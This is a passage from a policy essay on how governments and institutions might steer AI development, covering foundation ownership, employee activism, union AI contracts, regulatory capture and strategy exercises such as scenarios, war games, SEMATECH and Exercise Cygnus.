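Cautious borrowing and stable management are plausible reasons for a company to last, though, and patient owners should be more willing to pay for slow research. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) also found that companies performed better financially where the foundation kept more distance from their managers. By that standard, Anthropic's trust has a better design than OpenAI's foundation, because its trustees did not sit on the company's board when Fried and Reiter examined it.

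A company's survival is a poor measure of its benefit to the public. Novo Nordisk has made insulin for a century, and its foundation funds a lot of medical research. But the company charged high list prices for insulin in the United States for years, and cut some of them by up to 75% only after heavy political pressure. Fried and Reiter cite research finding that the company maximises its cash flows much as its competitors do. The foundation has little reason to object because it needs those profits for its grants. In 2025, when rivals were taking the company's weight-loss drug customers, the foundation replaced much of the company's board because it wanted faster change.

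Such a foundation protects a company from pressure for quick profits, but it does not necessarily lead the company to serve people who can't pay. An AI company's long-term survival could even conflict with its mission. If the company took its own warnings about AI seriously, it might have to abandon its best product, and an owner whose first duty is to preserve the business would find that hard to order.

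### Pressure from staff

In 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how much power AI staff have, but they used it to bring back an executive whom the safety-minded directors had dismissed. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

Staff have since tried to use this power to encourage caution. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter contained no threat to stop work, so its influence depended on how seriously officials took people who build the technology. Amodei called for a slowdown two months later, but how much the letter influenced him is unclear.

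On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke company policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

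Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true if a rule against sharing sensitive information also covered what an evaluator needed to know. A 2025 California law protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or their superiors, but it doesn't list private evaluators as recipients. Adding approved evaluators would make such disputes easier to settle, and companies could still forbid staff from sharing trade secrets with anyone else.

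The day before the announcement, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). People who leave stop contributing to work they consider dangerous, and their presence no longer makes the company look responsible. They can also speak more freely or work for a regulator. But if less cautious people replace them, the company may become more dangerous. Several of OpenAI's best-known safety advocates left after 2023, and the company continued to grow.

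Unlike those departures, the revolt of 2023 was a joint threat, and the board could keep the 700 employees by giving in. Resigning alone is enough for someone who only wants to stop taking part, but it gives the company no reason to change, because the company has already lost that person. Staff who want to change a company would do better to promise together to leave if it takes a specific step, such as releasing a model that its own safety team has rejected.

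Concessions that employees win from a company can be temporary. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

### A union agreement

A union contract lasts for a fixed term, and the workers it covers can enforce it. Video game performers in the American union SAG-AFTRA were on strike for more than ten months before winning an agreement on AI in 2025, which 95% of voting members approved. A game company now needs a performer's informed consent to use a digital replica of their voice or movements. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

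Without the suspension clause, a studio could use replicas of the striking actors to finish the game. The performers won the clause while studios still needed them.

Enforcement can also be fairly simple, without requiring a $2 million shareholding or an attorney general. Politico, an American news company, had agreed with its union to give notice before introducing AI that would affect journalists' work, and to keep people in charge of it. In 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the agreement with two AI products.

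These agreements bind companies that buy AI, so they affect developers only through demand. If enough employers have to get consent before replacing someone, tools that replace people become harder to sell and tools that assist them become relatively more attractive. But a contract protects the members who negotiated it. It does nothing for a millet farmer and may do little for a young actor who hasn't yet found work.

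### Amodei's request for limits

Fried and Reiter give a reason why neither legal devices nor staff can do enough. If one company gives up a dangerous but profitable project, a competitor without such restraints will take it on. Amodei's answer is a law that binds all the leading companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed:

- compulsory risk assessments and outside testing;
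- evaluators working inside the companies;
- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

He opposes a general pause. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company had supported his call for a slowdown in September. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

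The charge has a respectable basis in economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example because it keeps out newcomers. Suppose the assessments and tests cost each company $100 million a year. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 20% for a newcomer with annual revenue of $500 million. A compulsory wait could also preserve the order of the leading companies, since no company could use a breakthrough to overtake its rivals quickly.

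The main reply is that the rules would restrict Anthropic more than most companies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as building AI that improves AI, which the wait would delay. If China's companies did not have to wait, a 90-day delay could also erase most of Anthropic's lead over the best Chinese open-weight model. Companies that believe the danger is real also have a good reason to ask for a law, because agreeing among themselves to slow down could break competition law.

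A rule can be good even if a company supports it for commercial reasons. In 2009 Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, supported a law giving the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Its competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from the leading brand. But public health groups had wanted the law for years, and it banned most flavoured cigarettes.

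The details of a bill would reveal more than anyone's speeches. A rule that applies only above a high level of computing or capability would spare most newcomers, whereas requiring every developer to have a licence would mainly protect large companies. A law would be worth little if it let companies choose their evaluators, or redact the evaluators' evidence as Anthropic did with METR's. Regulatory capture would be the better explanation if Anthropic's lobbyists worked to weaken a regulator's power to block training while keeping the paperwork that burdens small competitors. The charge of capture would be very hard to sustain if they instead defended that power when a regulator was about to use it on Claude.

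## Scenarios, games and planning exercises

A government that wants to steer AI has to choose among taxes, public models, coalitions and rules for companies before it knows how fast AI will improve or how other governments will respond. Strategy exercises are a structured way to test plans against possible futures. They cost very little compared with the plans they test, but there is little evidence that they improve decisions, and some well-run exercises have led to almost nothing.

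### Four methods

| Method | What the planners do | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | Describe several possible futures and try a plan in each | Would the plan still work if we are wrong about the future? | Which future is likely? |
| Backcasting | Start from a future they want and work back to the present | What would have to happen first, and by when? | Is the goal right, and will others cooperate? |
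| Role-played game | Act as governments, companies or others, and respond to each other's moves | How might other people react to the plan? | How often would they react that way? |
| Technology roadmapping | Agree as an industry on technical targets and dates | Which problems must each company solve, and when? | Does the public need the product? |

Suppose a health ministry wants every hospital to have a reliable AI assistant for nurses by 2032. Backcasting might show that trials have to end by 2030, so hospitals have to start collecting data by 2028, and the ministry needs the money in next year's budget. In a game, the person playing the supplier might expose a risk the timetable missed by tripling the price in 2033, once the hospitals depend on the product. The ministry could use scenarios to test whether the plan would still make sense if free models could do the same work by 2029.

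A technology roadmap is narrower than the strategic roadmaps of Webb or of Acemoglu and Johnson because it assumes the companies already want to reach the target.

American and French government agencies began using scenarios in the 1950s. The oil company Shell adopted them in the late 1960s and became famous for responding well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of America's 1,000 largest companies reported using scenarios, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Shell's success is only one case, and companies adopted the method long before anyone had tested it properly.

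### Carnegie's four worlds

In October 2026, three analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, used scenarios to advise middle powers in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The scenarios vary in how fast the best AI improves and in the size of the "frontier premium", the analysts' term for how far the leading models outperform cheap ones, including those anyone can download.

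The Chokepoint World scenario combines fast progress with a large gap. Large amounts of computing produce dramatic gains, and one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. The leaders also learn to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, so it has the reason and the ability to keep the best models to itself, as it briefly did in June 2026.

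Going by their names, the other three worlds presumably match the remaining combinations as shown below. The strategies in those three rows are inferred from the two variables.

| World | Progress | Gap | Suitable strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States needs, to secure access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate for a place in the top tier, and use the time to develop alternatives |
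| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Put cheap models to work throughout the economy before competitors do |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adapt cheap models carefully to the country's own industries |

Leicht and Ball's advice to compete at putting AI to use fits the last two worlds best.

Winter-Levy and colleagues judge that controlling an essential part of the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that are most dangerous for middle powers. If the gap is large, a country that makes an essential machine can bargain for access to the best models. If the gap is small, access is worth less, but the country still earns money because AI developers need the machine. Where the right choice is unclear, Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to gather information and keep their options open.

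They also warn against waiting too long, citing Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors and China's in infrastructure for electric vehicles. Both investments are well known because they succeeded. Japan's Fifth Generation computer and France's Andromède cloud project were also big national investments, but they failed, so the two successes are weak evidence of a government's chances.

The two variables are not fully independent, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge, because progress that depends on huge amounts of computing may also put the leader further ahead. Faster progress also widens the gap in ability even if followers stay the same number of days behind. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed one. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR measured, a 93-day lead lets the leader complete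 tasks about 1.8 times as long. If that length doubled only once a year, the figure would be about 1.2. A world with fast progress and a small gap may therefore be hard to sustain.

### Adding a third variable

The case for supply-chain leverage depends on which variables the analysts chose. Suppose a government can afford either a position in the supply chain or a programme to speed up the use of AI, and its economists estimate the value of each in billions of dollars.

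| World | Supply-chain position | Faster adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chokepoint World | 90 | 20 |
| Tiered Access | 60 | 30 |
| Transform or Die | 30 | 70 |
| Adopt for Advantage | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 52.5 | 42.5 |

If the four worlds are equally likely, the supply-chain position is better on average. Its worst result is also better, at 30 against 20.

A third variable is whether the United States can replace the country's machines within a few years. Suppose replacement would cut the value of the supply-chain position by two-thirds in every world, lowering its average to 17.5. The government should then choose that position only if it thinks the chance of replacement is below about 29%.

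Fast progress could make replacement easier, since better AI may help American engineers design their own machines. If replacement happened in both of the fast worlds but neither of the slow ones, the position would be worth 32.5 on average and adoption would be the better choice. In Chokepoint World, the country would lose most of its leverage when it needed it most. A promise of access in return for help wouldn't remove the problem. Forethought recommends asking for such promises, but concedes that it is hard to see what Britain could do if the United States broke one.

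A different third variable, what the AI is for, matters more for steering. Both of Carnegie's variables concern how much AI a country can get. A government could get full access to the best American model and still have no tool for diagnosing diseased millet, because nobody had collected the photographs needed to build one. If companies neglect much of what a country needs, paying for datasets and specialised tools would be useful in all four worlds, and might help more than leverage would.

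### What AI games have found

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is the largest published study of AI strategy games. It covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. The researchers helped design the game.

Four teams play, two as governments and two as technology companies. In each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI technologies and chooses up to two other actions, such as passing a law or stealing a rival's secrets. Teams choose without seeing each other's moves, and can keep some moves secret afterwards. The facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling a die.

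Several patterns recurred across the games. Teams playing companies assured governments that safety came first, but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments reacted slowly. Somebody usually stole model weights or research secrets, sometimes ruining another team's strategy near the end. Companies sided with their own governments, and the side losing the race often used force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it, for example by nationalising a company. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors, and often a pause in development.

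Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that information and lobbying are not enough to change how companies and governments develop AI, and that their incentives have to change. Economists who favour steering agree, but the games are weak evidence for this view. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results. A facilitator who expects races to cause wars may unintentionally decide more of the doubtful cases in favour of war. The three had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players came from groups already worried about AI, and all five conference sessions took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk.

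The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, to show players that progress might surprise them. To the designers' dismay, the faster pace proved surprisingly accurate. This is a good argument for including futures that planners consider too extreme.

In more recent games, players act as the US president's senior national security officials and recommend a response to an emergency. By October 2025 the American research institute RAND had run nine such scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, who works on the series. The two-hour sessions added up to more than 1,400 player-hours, an average of about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of one scenario, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*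 (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another scenario.

Repeating a scenario with different players helps to separate what the situation encourages from what one unusual group did. RAND's reports also turn discussions into proposals. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), based on a scenario about AI and biological threats, sets out capabilities the government would need, including early warning of outbreaks and monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads.

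Governments outside the United States now take part in such exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In Canada, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet co-hosted the workshop behind Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. An office like that can take findings directly to ministers, which a university usually cannot do.

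Most of these exercises are about how to respond to dangerous AI after it arrives, so participants learn little about how to change what companies build. A game about steering AI development would need different players, such as a hospital buying software, a start-up deciding what to make, and an investor who can withdraw money. A player in charge of taxes could equalise the rates on labour and software and see whether the start-up changed its product or the investor hired a lobbyist.

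AI models could play such a game thousands of times, which would show how often each outcome occurs, something a few dozen human games can't do reliably. But the results would only describe how the models play. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used leading models as players in simulated nuclear crises and found that Claude managed escalation much as skilled human leaders do, while GPT tended towards wishful thinking. If a model were too optimistic, running more games wouldn't correct the error.

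### Whether scenarios change experts' minds

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on experts who plan American roads, railways and ports. They held one workshop at each of three transport agencies and asked the experts, before and after they used the scenarios, which long-term investments they supported. Each expert spent the morning on a single scenario, voted with poker chips on what would be useful in it, and then joined the rest of the group to compare all the scenarios.

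In the first workshop, the experts changed their recommendation or confidence in 55% of the judgments, and in the second they did so in about 69%. Average confidence in the second workshop hardly changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%, so the scenarios didn't make the experts more cautious overall. But in the third workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

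The workshops had no control group, and some people would answer differently the second time anyway. The 351 recommendations in the third workshop also came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than the large number suggests. In the second workshop, however, when experts changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their own morning scenario, and 69% were against it if it was wasteful in that scenario. Random changes of mind can't easily explain this pattern.

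This is good evidence that scenarios influence judgment, but they can also distort it. An expert who sees a single future becomes more favourable to whatever suits it, however unlikely that future is. Officials who spend two hours on one vivid AI crisis may then want to prepare mainly for that crisis. Whoever writes the scenario therefore has a lot of influence, and a ministry shouldn't leave the task to a company that sells a solution to the crisis. Showing people several futures, as the Canadian workshop and the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* do, should reduce the distortion. The centre's five scenarios range from a new slump in AI to an explosion of machine intelligence.

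Experts who were already very confident changed their views least. In the first workshop, 36% of their judgments changed after one scenario, compared with almost 70% of everyone else's. An exercise may therefore have the least effect on a minister or chief executive who has already decided.

Scenarios may also help organisations see what they could do together. The World Economic Forum (2023) summarises research on organisations that planned jointly for the uncertainty of Brexit. They began to see that, as a group, they could influence things each had thought beyond its control. A coalition of middle powers might benefit in the same way, although feeling able to act doesn't guarantee that its members would act.

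### Whether foresight pays

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed managers at 83 multinational firms in Europe in 2008. They asked how complex and changeable the firms' markets were and how much work the firms did to anticipate change. They called a firm "vigilant" if its foresight matched its need, and only 36% were. In 2015 they compared the firms' results.

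| Measure | Vigilant firms | All firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average profitability in 2015 | 16% | 12% |
| Average growth in market value, 2008 to 2015 | 75% | 25% |

Firms that did more foresight than their markets required lost 6% of their market value on average, though the comparison probably included fewer than ten such firms.

The study found a correlation, which may exist because well-managed firms are better at both foresight and making money. Rohrbeck and Kum checked for this by looking at profits in 2008, and found that the best performers that year were less prepared than the worst. That makes good management a less likely explanation. But if the vigilant firms started with poor results, they had more room to rise, and some would have recovered whatever they did. Eight of the 20 or so vigilant firms moved up within their industries, compared with 9% of the others.

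Recovery alone wouldn't explain why vigilant firms made up 63% of the most profitable firms in 2015, compared with 24% of the least profitable. But the profit figures cover only 70 firms and the market value figures only 42, so a few unusual companies could account for much of the difference. The study is also about profit, not public benefit. A company that anticipates change well might use that skill to serve the public, or to make its customers dependent before a regulator notices.

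### The semiconductor roadmap and SEMATECH

In 1986 Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales. The next year, 14 American companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium in Texas. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year and the members roughly matched it. The companies first hoped to develop manufacturing methods together, but they didn't want to share their best secrets. SEMATECH therefore concentrated on getting better equipment from American suppliers, which all the members needed.

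From 1992 the semiconductor industry wrote a shared technology roadmap covering about 15 years. It set out how small the parts of a chip should be in each generation, and when each generation should arrive. A typical generation reduced the length and width of the parts by 30%, so each transistor took up about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

Shared dates made it less risky for suppliers to invest, because each could expect the others to be ready in the same year. A chip maker can't print finer patterns until the optical machines, the light-sensitive chemicals and the inspection tools are all ready, so a chemical company that invests three years before the machines arrive earns nothing in the meantime. The roadmap also marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to reach, which showed researchers where to concentrate.

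American companies regained the lead in the early 1990s, but SEMATECH doesn't deserve all the credit, because Intel's processors were selling extremely well and South Korean firms were taking the memory market from Japan. In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that SEMATECH's members cut their total research spending by about $300 million. The members may have stopped duplicating each other's work, but the cut also suggests that the public money did not lead them to do more research overall.

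The fees favoured large companies. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in sales would therefore have paid 5%, and one with $3 billion only 0.5%. Some small companies complained that the government was helping their biggest rivals.

The roadmap is a better model for coordinating AI development than for changing its direction. Chip companies already wanted smaller transistors, and the roadmap helped them get there. AI developers and hospitals could agree that an assistant for nurses should make fewer than one serious error in 10,000 notes by 2028 and one in 100,000 by 2030. Suppliers of data, tests and software would then know what to prepare. But somebody would first have to decide that hospitals need the assistant and provide the money to buy it.

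### The Dutch energy transition

The Dutch government wanted a bigger change. From 2001 it tried "transition management", a method close to backcasting, in which participants imagined a sustainable energy system decades ahead, worked out possible routes to it and tested them in small experiments. The Ministry of Economic Affairs organised forums for companies, researchers, officials and campaigners. The head of Shell's Dutch business chaired the task force that oversaw the forums.

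Kern and Smith (2008), in *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability?*, credit the project with considerable achievements but warn that its approach "risks capture by the incumbent energy regime", which would undermine the original ambitions. Established companies had the expertise and staff that the forums needed, but they also had refineries, power stations and gas networks to protect. If such companies hold 12 of a forum's 20 seats and the forum decides by consensus, it will probably favour cleaner versions of what they already sell.

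The Dutch government also had a financial interest in the old energy system. *The role of incumbents in the Dutch energy transition* (Smink, 2016) cites an estimate that 20% of the state's budget came from activities related to fossil fuels. If the ministry had fully succeeded, the state would have had to replace that revenue.

Renewable sources supplied 2.6% of the energy the Netherlands used in 2006 and 3.8% in 2010, while the average in the European Union rose from 9.0% to 12.4%. The forums may be one reason the Dutch share remained low, but the country's plentiful natural gas and near absence of rivers suitable for hydropower may be others. Four years is also a short test of a plan for several decades, though politicians didn't keep the plan going that long. Elektor's *Energy is too important to be left to politics* reports that a later coalition agreement did not mention the transition.

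*Policy design without democracy?* examines how participants in the Dutch programme saw its relationship to democracy. It notes that elections can make governments short-sighted but can also give a long-term policy legitimacy. A forum that voters have hardly heard of avoids electoral pressure, but few people outside the industry will object when a new coalition drops its plans.

### Exercise Cygnus

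In October 2016 the British government spent three days rehearsing a severe influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, including ministers, health officials and local emergency planners. The government's report, completed in 2017, concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic. Among other problems, nobody had a good plan for care homes and home carers if hospitals had to discharge large numbers of patients.

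Cygnus worked as an exercise because it exposed serious weaknesses more than three years before Covid-19. It produced 22 detailed lessons, but by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight. Officials had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The report also stayed secret until 2020, so care homes and opposition politicians couldn't ask why the work had stopped.

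After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation that helped the government pass a coronavirus law quickly in March 2020. But the exercise had rehearsed an influenza pandemic rather than a coronavirus one, and the plans it tested assumed that officials would manage the spread of influenza without trying to stop it. Planners can reduce the risk of preparing for the wrong emergency by funding capabilities that would help in many, such as spare laboratory capacity. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) takes this approach to AI.

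### Who should take part, and with what money

SEMATECH's members could use the results in their own factories and had already paid for part of the work. The Dutch forums also included powerful companies, but the plan required some of them to give up profitable businesses. Cygnus brought together many of the right people, who then went back to jobs with other priorities. An exercise meant to steer AI would need to avoid both failures.

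AI companies should attend the exercise because they know what is technically possible, and an outsider could easily set an absurd target. They should not chair it or choose its goal. If the subject is AI in hospitals, nurses and patients should help to set the goal, along with small suppliers that hope to replace the large ones. The government would have to pay the nurses and patients for their time, because a nurse who attends ten meetings loses ten days' work, while a large company can send a salaried specialist to every one. An opposition politician should also take part, because the programme may have to survive a change of government.

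At least one participant must be able to commit public money, which in practice means including a senior finance ministry official as well as the minister whose department would do the work. The minister should have to publicly accept or reject every recommendation within, say, three months. Each accepted recommendation would get a named official, a deadline and a budget, and the national auditor would report on progress every year. Governments may have to keep some details of a security exercise secret, but they can still publish how many recommendations remain unfinished.

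The government should set the money aside before the exercise begins. A £50 million fund split across 22 recommendations would provide about £2.3 million for each, which might pay for a dataset or a trial in several hospitals. Participants would be tempted to make recommendations just to use up the fund, so any money left after two years should go back to the treasury. If the government can't promise any money, it would do better to cancel the exercise and spend the three days on the unfinished recommendations from the previous one.
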